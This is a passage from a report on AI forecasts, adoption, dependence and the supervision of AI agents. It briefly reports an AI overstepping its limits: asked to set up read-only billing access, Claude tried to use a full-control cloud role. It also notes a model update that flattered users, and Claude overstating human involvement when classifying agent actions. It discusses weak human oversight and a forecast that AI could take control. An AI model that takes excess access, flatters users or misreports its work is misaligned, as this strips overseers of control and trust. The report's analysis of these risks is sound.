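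The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read the report as showing that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This put the company five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, the team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

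The team tried several methods. Extending Anthropic's recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the company's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains its staff report gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the team's main model, which simulates many possible futures with different settings. The team kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 and took their median date. When they also required an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

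This agreement is weaker than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with rivals, nearly all the dates are too early. The filtering has another problem. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures had a 1.7-fold acceleration by November, and those futures have extreme settings that also make later progress very fast. A result this unlikely under the model is a reason to doubt the model as well as its settings, and the team reached no firm conclusion about what was wrong.

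According to thezvi, METR's own team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These misses are evidence that informed people had been too cautious in their forecasts about AI research, as they had been about mathematics, but they don't show that the new dates are right.

### Where forecasters stand now

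The best-known forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are about different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human team without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
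| thezvi, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under a 50% chance in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Marcus, November 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Probably not this decade |

An AI that could run a research laboratory might still be worse than a good lawyer or head teacher, so a date for automating AI research needn't conflict with a much later date for automating every occupation. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because the AI Futures Project thinks all white-collar work could well be automated before 2028, and that milestone is close to the experts' one.

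The group expects that once AI can take over AI research, it will quickly improve itself until it can do nearly everything else. Most experts on the panel evidently disagree, or they expect AI to take much longer to become able to take over the research. They were surveyed before METR's report on Anthropic, and similar panels have underestimated AI in the past. A forecast that requires AI to beat strong professionals in every such occupation also depends on the occupation where progress is slowest.

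In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator thezvi broadly welcomes the shift to earlier dates but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an automated AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. Cotra, who now works at METR, gave no date, but she interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

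Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called the scenario a work of fiction and argued that events were far more likely to turn out differently. He is right about the detailed story, for the reason Lifland gives, but that is little evidence about the general pace of progress. Marcus also treated Kokotajlo's later dates as support for his own view, but Kokotajlo has since returned to 2027. Marcus complained that companies benefit from such predictions because they need to raise enormous sums. That is a reason to check the evidence the companies publish, but the predictions could still be right.

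Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world works, and that an intelligent system needs to predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. If he is right, scores could keep rising on text and coding tasks while progress elsewhere stalls. His view fits the weak results on physical tasks, but developers might add the missing abilities to language models without starting again.

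Toby Ord accepts that progress has been fast and expects it to slow noticeably from 2027. Developers have recently gained a lot by increasing reinforcement learning and letting models work longer on each answer. They used little of either at first, so multiplying both many times over took little compute, but the next few multiplications will take far more. His argument depends on developers not finding another source of improvement that takes little compute to scale, as they did when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

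Bengio and colleagues don't choose a date. Their report describes four scenarios for 2030, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up with advice from experts:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
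| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants and correct some of their own mistakes | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | The growth of computer chips' power |
| Progress accelerates | Match or exceed people at cognitive work and revise their own broad goals | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

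The report calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities. It was published in February 2026 and forecast, based on a seven-month doubling time, that models would be able to complete software projects of several hours with 80% success by 2027 or 2028. By Naam's figure, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours early in 2026.

A month of work is about 160 hours, two doublings from 40. On the kind of task METR uses, models would reach that length in about seven months at the latest rate and 14 months at the long-run rate, well before 2030. But in the scenario where progress continues, AI systems also learn on the job and deal with a range of people, and METR's tasks don't test either ability well.

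## How far models have entered work and daily life

Even a correct forecast of models' abilities does not settle how soon people will use them. So far, people have taken up AI much faster than it has changed their employers' financial results. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, but only a minority of companies can identify any effect of AI on their earnings.

### From 100 million users to 1.2 billion

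ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026, according to the OpenAI announcements collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Weekly use more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and grew by half in the following year. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had projected. More than 100 million customers now pay for it, about one for every twelve weekly users.

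A weekly user may have asked only one question that week. Google says its Gemini app has a billion monthly users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026) warns against comparing that figure with ChatGPT's weekly one. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about a quarter of the weekly counts.

Comparisons with earlier products depend on the starting date. Facebook took six years to reach a billion users according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), but eight and a half according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The first figure probably counts from 2006, when Facebook opened to the public, and the second from 2004, when it started at Harvard. It passed a billion monthly users in 2012. ChatGPT was faster by either count, but it started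 with a much larger potential audience. About 2.5 billion people were online in 2012 and about 6 billion are now, so Facebook had reached about 40% of internet users and ChatGPT has reached about 20%.

Younger people use generative AI much more than older people. In OECD countries, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used it in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Among the older group, 43% saw no need for it. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found in February and March that 22% of adults had used AI almost every day in the past month and 16% had not used it at all.

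### Why surveys of firms disagree

At the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes much of the difference between these figures to what each survey counts. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% counted by worker.

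Weighting firms by size closes only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, weighted the Bureau's own survey by employment, which raised the figure from 18% to 32%. The 78% comes from a separate survey of senior executives, who may know more about their firms' use of AI than the people who fill in the Census form, or may feel more pressure to report using it. All these figures include light use, and only 12% of workers used generative AI daily.

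The Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, but it has changed the question twice in a year:

| Survey date | Wording | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| December 2025 | AI in any business function | about 18% |
| Early May 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
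| Mid-October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| Late October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the late 2025 jump in firms' reported AI use to a change in the wording of the survey question. The old question missed uses such as marketing and accounting. In the European Union, only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production.

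The second change followed an executive order of 29 September that directs US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The Census Bureau began using the new wording on 19 October, according to a notice quoted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). In that round, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*), though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose slightly, from 27% to 28%, so the small drop in the table isn't good evidence of a decline.

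Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* argued last winter that business adoption had stalled, partly because the Census figure for the largest firms, based on the old question, had fallen. Other surveys also showed a lull, so it may have been real, but it didn't last. On the new question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

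Surveys by organisations with a stake in the results give much higher figures. Bank of America (2026) found that 84% of owners of small and mid-sized businesses use AI in some capacity, while the Census Bureau's averages for firms with fewer than 100 employees range from 21% to 28%. A bank's survey may reach businesses that use digital tools more than most, and "in some capacity" includes owners who used AI only once, months ago, to draft an email.

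### Spending, earnings and jobs

Payment records are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, found that 56.8% of its US customers paid for AI in October 2026, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Median AI spending across all customers was $16.32 per employee a month, less than the price of a typical chatbot subscription. Among the 1% that spent most, the median was $10,200, more than 600 times as much. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of these firms account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Those customers are more digital than most US firms, so the average firm probably spends less.

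Spending also understates growth in use, because prices are falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 41% between March and late summer. A firm with a constant budget could therefore process about 70% more text.

PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in 2025 and is projected to be $25 billion in 2026, and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. The 2025 figure is well below the $20 billion annualised rate from the end of that year, partly because an annualised rate multiplies the latest month's revenue by twelve. This growth is extremely fast for companies of that size, but may not be fast enough for investors. Mint quotes an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that planned infrastructure spending would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to pay off, when the industry was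 earning about $50 billion.

Returns for the companies buying AI have been slower to appear. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 37% attributed some of their company's operating earnings to AI, about the same as the year before, although 80% believed that AI had made them personally more productive. Some of those personal gains may be imaginary, as they were for the programmers in METR's first trial, and others may be lost when work has to wait for somebody else's approval.

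People who pay nothing for generative AI also benefit from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that US consumers get $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they pay for it, an amount that company earnings don't include.

**Employment** has changed little overall. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. That forecast may be too large, since the share of McKinsey's respondents who had predicted job cuts in 2025 was about double the share who now report them.

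Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford used payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. They compared jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all jobs at a firm equally. But this doesn't rule out that firms cut junior programmers first when interest rates rose in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

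Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found in the same year that the mix of occupations in the US workforce was changing little faster than in earlier periods of new technology. This can be true alongside the Stanford finding. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment changes total employment by less than 0.3%, which would barely show up in a study of the whole workforce. The Stanford finding is a reason to watch entry-level hiring closely, but it isn't yet clear how much of the fall is due to AI and how much to the end of a hiring boom.

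### Does slow diffusion leave time to adapt?

The share of US firms using AI rose by a little over a third between December 2025 and October 2026. At METR's latest rate, the length of software tasks that models can complete would have grown nearly sevenfold in those ten months. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a share, unlike task length, can't exceed 100%. But adoption still has much room to grow. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or under 4% of a 40-hour week.

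Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected a gap like this. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes four stages: inventing a better method, building products on it, people's first use of those products, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. Inventions can come quickly, but the later stages depend on how fast people, firms and laws change. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. They expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because models there have to be shown to work under real conditions.

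Electricity is a precedent for slow adoption. The first US power stations opened in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in US factories in 1899 and didn't pass half until around 1920. At first, factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the building to suit the work.

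However, AI could spread faster than electric motors did, because software needs no new wiring. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated in 2024 that nearly 40% of US adults of working age had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it became widely available, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three. Within a day, an AI company can replace the model behind a chatbot with a billion users. Unlike a motor, a coding agent can also help adapt the workplace to itself, by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because agents could help them build it.

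The disagreement is partly about how much companies must change to use AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that companies would have to reorganise a great deal to use mediocre models, but could take on an agent that works like a remote employee in almost the same way as they hire a person. If he is right, the slow spread of today's tools is a poor guide to how fast better ones will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint statement with people who had written the AI 2027 scenario, in which both sides accepted that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. So part of their dispute is about what AI will be able to do, and evidence about how quickly it spreads can't settle that part.

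The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor better. Large companies scaled up agents, but the share with higher earnings didn't change, and the few companies that report large gains redesigned their work. But an average over all firms can be falsely reassuring. The 1% of Ramp's customers that spend $10,200 per employee are evidently well ahead of the median firm. And if AI speeds up AI research, only a handful of laboratories need to adopt it before everyone else faces much more capable models.

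### How use turns into dependence

People come to depend on a tool when giving it up would hurt them more than adopting it helped. A company can therefore depend heavily on a model even when the measured returns from it are low. Suppose 20 people answer 1,000 customer messages a day. The company introduces a model and doesn't replace the 15 employees who leave over the next two years, so five people and the model now answer the 1,000 messages. If the model becomes unavailable, the five can answer only 250, and hiring and training replacements takes months. Even if the company saved only a modest amount each year after paying for the model, it could face a very large loss without it.

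Direct evidence is scarce. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports that 75% of small businesses that use AI told the US Chamber of Commerce that limits on access would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies against rules that would impose such limits. Businesses that gave this answer may also still have a workable alternative.

People's skills can also fade when they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain the drop, and the AI was a specialised image recogniser, not a foundation model.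 But if the doctors did lose skill, it happened within months, even though they were experienced.

Companies can lose the ability to check a model's work in the same way. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI use grew. Engineers who haven't read the code will find it harder to take over when the agent that wrote it fails.

### One fault in many services

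Bommasani and colleagues used the term "homogenisation" for many services inheriting one model's flaws. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject one suitable applicant in 1,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, all three reject one in ten, even though each employer's error rate is still 10%.

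Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers, too, can lose when they use the same hiring algorithm. In their model, firms choose from the same candidates, and each can use a shared algorithm or its own less accurate judgement. The algorithm may be each firm's best choice whatever the others do. But if they all use it, their rankings are identical, so a second firm's ranking adds no information, and the firms can together hire worse staff than if each had used its own judgement.

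Organizations that buy models from different suppliers can still get the same errors from them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Accurate models from different companies were especially likely to share errors. The choice of suppliers is also narrow. In April, 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

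Several incidents show how shared faults spread:

| Date | What happened | Who lost service or got a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | New monitoring software overloaded the systems that manage OpenAI's servers | Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services, for about four hours |
| April 2025 | OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas | ChatGPT users, until OpenAI reversed it days later |
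| June 2025 | Anthropic cut the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude models at a few days' notice | Windsurf's customers |
| November 2025 | An oversized configuration file crashed part of the network company Cloudflare | Users of ChatGPT, Claude and many unrelated sites, for several hours |

The Cloudflare failure is the most instructive for a firm with a backup supplier, because two competing chatbots went down together. The flattery problem was harder to notice than an outage, because a company may not find out for weeks that its model has started approving poor plans.

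Users can also depend on a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its manner. All these disruptions were short, and most happened before agents were widely used, so we can infer little from them about how much harm losing a major model for a month would do.

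### Steering a technology before its effects are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why new technologies are hard to control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know which changes are needed. Once the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the car's most serious drawback was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time congestion and pollution were obvious, people had already laid out cities for driving.

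Rapid improvement makes the first half of this dilemma worse, because each study describes a model that its developer soon replaces. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to ask people when they use AI, and for what tasks, as part of a daily record of their time, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*. The survey will be the first federal one of its kind and will run for two years from January 2027. Before the last interview, the length of task that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold at METR's latest rate, or about elevenfold at the long-run rate. Meanwhile, people grow more dependent on AI, whichever model is current.

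Central control makes it easier, in one respect, to change a model after it is widely used. A company can correct a known fault in a model it hosts far more easily than a carmaker could alter every car on the road. When a version of GPT-4o flattered users, for example, OpenAI withdrew it from all of them within days. A company can't do this with models whose parameters anyone can download, and no developer can restore the staff its customers have let go or the skills they have lost.

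Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options they can easily reverse and to keep looking for signs of error, rather than try to predict everything. A company using AI, for example, could keep enough trained people to run an essential service by hand, and practise the switch before it is needed. These precautions cost money every year and bring no return until something fails, so companies facing competition will be tempted to drop them.

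### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to society as a whole. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each of these roles, the people who run institutions will have less reason to care what everyone else wants. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do.

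Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose the ability to correct course even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Each company that replaces staff with AI and each ministry that automates a decision may be acting sensibly, and those that refuse may lose to competitors. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that need fewer workers have more money for lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies is less likely to restrain them.

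Critics reply that AI systems faithfully serving people would help them foresee and resist this. A voter could ask a capable assistant which policies threaten her interests, and citizens could own shares in the companies that replace them. Political influence also doesn't depend only on work, since pensioners do well in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that knowing about a problem doesn't solve it when each party gains by continuing, as with overfishing. Pensioners also live among working relatives and voters who expect to grow old, so their position is weak evidence about a society where hardly anyone's work is needed.

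Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. That would preserve people's bargaining power as long as the checking is real and employers can't do without it. The fall in human code review at one company is evidence against this, but the economy-wide figures are still far from what Kulveit and colleagues describe. An employment cut of 0.7% over three years would leave employers and governments almost as dependent on people as they are now.

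## Why less supervision raises the stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of checking AI. If they are right, the damage from AI mistakes will depend heavily on how often people check and what they can still change when they do. The longer an agent works alone, the more damage a mistake can do before anyone notices, and this added damage can outweigh a large improvement in the agent's reliability.

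### What the person still does

Engineers were defining levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The car industry has a similar scale for self-driving.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the person using the agent. They show how an agent at each level would handle the same request, for a report on generative AI's effect on the US economy:

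| Level | The person's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the person plans and does the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work with the person, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the research, but asks the person for preferences and feedback along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone and stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs permission |
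| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report; the person can only read its logs or switch it off |

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) defines six levels of autonomy, starting with no AI. The levels are named after the AI's role, so a "consultant" is an AI that helps when asked, not a person who advises an agent. The paper also lists the risks each level adds. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills, and those who use it as a consultant may trust it too much. A fully autonomous agent could pursue the wrong goal or concentrate power in a few hands.

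*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but that depends on the definition. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Coding agents already write and run code routinely, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how well those limits constrain them.

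A developer can give a very capable model little autonomy by making it ask before every action, or give a simple program a lot of autonomy by letting it run calculations unsupervised. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision. Morris and colleagues agree that better models make higher levels of autonomy possible, but that nobody has to use those levels.

The autonomy a model is capable of can therefore differ from the autonomy its users grant. Feng and colleagues propose measuring the former by testing the model alone and then adding human help in stages, from simple approvals to detailed advice, until it succeeds often enough. Only records of real use can show how much autonomy people grant. Users lose some of a model's value if they grant it less autonomy than it can handle, and expose themselves, and sometimes others, to its mistakes if they grant more.

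### How a mistake turns into harm

If a chatbot recommends deleting the wrong database, no damage is done unless somebody follows its advice, whereas an agent with access to the database can delete it immediately. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) call this "directness of impact" in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, and think it is one of four properties that make a system more of an agent. The other three are reaching a goal without being told how, acting as if pursuing a measurable objective, and making long plans whose steps depend on one another.

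Mitchell and colleagues use a false alarm from 1980 to show why a delay before acting matters. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared the different warning systems and discovered the error. A system that launched missiles automatically would have given them no chance to check.

Long tasks also let mistakes build on one another. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in every 100 steps, doesn't notice it, and relies on its earlier steps in each new one. If a person checks the work every ten steps, a typical mistake will affect about five later steps before the check. If the person checks every 1,000 steps, it will affect about 500, and there will probably be around nine other mistakes to untangle. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes reduce this problem.

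Companies can run many copies of an agent at once, and all the copies share the same faults. Suppose 1,000 employees each receive the same kind of misleading invoice, and each independently has a 1% chance of paying it. About ten will pay, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 30 will. If 1,000 copies of a model handle the invoices instead, with the same 1% chance of error but identical responses, there is a 99% chance that none will pay and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average loss is the same, but only the company using the model has a realistic chance of losing 1,000 payments at once. Real copies see different information and don't always respond identically, so the risk would fall somewhere between these extremes.

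Shared behaviour can also cause harm through decisions that each look minor. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising housing costs across the United States. Someone reviewing the recommended rents one at a time would have had little reason to object.

Instructions leave gaps, and the agent has to fill them. An employee given a vague request can usually rely on years of learning what the company would never want. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account, which would have granted far more access than requested. An automated check blocked it. More detailed instructions can close some gaps, but a person who has to specify every step gains little from using an agent.

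Finally, people can't review everything agents do, and they often miss problems in what they do review. Until recently, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for the user's approval by default before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

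Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

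The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with the automated check. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

### Fewer errors per action, more errors in total

Reliability is a rate, but the amount of harm also depends on how much agents do. The number of serious errors that nobody catches beforehand is the number of unreviewed actions multiplied by the error rate:

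| Unreviewed actions | Error rate | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

In the second row, the model is ten times as reliable as in the first but causes ten times as many errors, because people let it take 100 times as many actions. To keep the total at 100 errors, it would have to be 100 times as reliable as in the first row.

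Better reliability is also one reason the amount of unreviewed work grows. A user who sees a tenth as many errors as before may sensibly decide to check less and delegate more. Even if each user judges their own risk correctly, the total number of errors can rise.

Society can be better off even when agents make more errors. Suppose each action is worth $1 and each serious error costs $5,000. In the first row, agents produce $1 million of value and $500,000 of damage. In the second, they produce $100 million of value and $5 million of damage, so the net benefit is much larger. The total number of errors still matters if the damage falls on people who don't share in the benefit, if some errors are too severe for money to repair, or if the people who deal with errors have limited time. For example, a bank's fraud team that can handle 200 cases a year could keep up with the 100 errors in the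 first row but not the 1,000 in the second.

The same reasoning applies to better supervision. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, people would let through 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, and the automated check would let through about 110. But if using the check led agents to do more work, and so to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as when people did the checking.

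### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed public data on how autonomously AI agents work in real use. It analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. It measured uninterrupted work by the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

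Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew quickly, however, and other measures changed with users' experience and the difficulty of the task:

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | October 2025 and January 2026 | From under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | New and experienced users | About 20% and over 40% |
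| Turns that the user interrupts | New and experienced users | 5% and about 9% |
| Actions with some human involvement, in customers' agents | Simplest and most complex tasks | 87% and 67% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | August and December 2025 | 5.4 and 3.3 |

Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Either way, an interruption often comes after the agent has already acted.

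Claude also stops by itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it does this more often than people interrupt it. Of these stops, 35% are to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% are to get approval or confirmation before acting. The pauses are useful only if they come at the right moments, and the study couldn't establish whether they do.

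Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled among Anthropic's own staff, while interventions fell. A comparison with METR's time horizons is less convincing. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours, while the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. But an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Anthropic also warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

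Nearly half of the actions by customers' agents were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic's staff checked, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. But customers may also review the results later in ways that Anthropic can't see.

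These figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and supervision has loosened since then. By August, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. That month, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action. The user sees a request only when the check keeps blocking the agent or the agent asks for approval. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other apps.

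Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes leaving an agent to work from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and finding three finished code changes in the morning. Nobody was watching during those seven hours, so a person could intervene only after the work was done. This anecdote comes from marketing material and doesn't show how common such long runs are.

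### What could limit the damage

Permissions can limit an agent's autonomy however capable it is. A company can keep an agent away from its payment system or let it read records without changing them. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, and despite their paper's sweeping title, they see benefits in agents that work within such limits. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool, which would be slow and expensive for products that change every week.

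The main weakness of permissions is that people remove them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox, which isolates an agent from other systems, is safe but takes a lot of work to maintain, because somebody must configure each new capability. Requests for approval take less work to set up but soon become tiresome. By August, 62% of users had switched off all permission requests at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. Chan and colleagues add that competition pushes companies to reduce supervision, since an agent that needs less human attention costs less to use.

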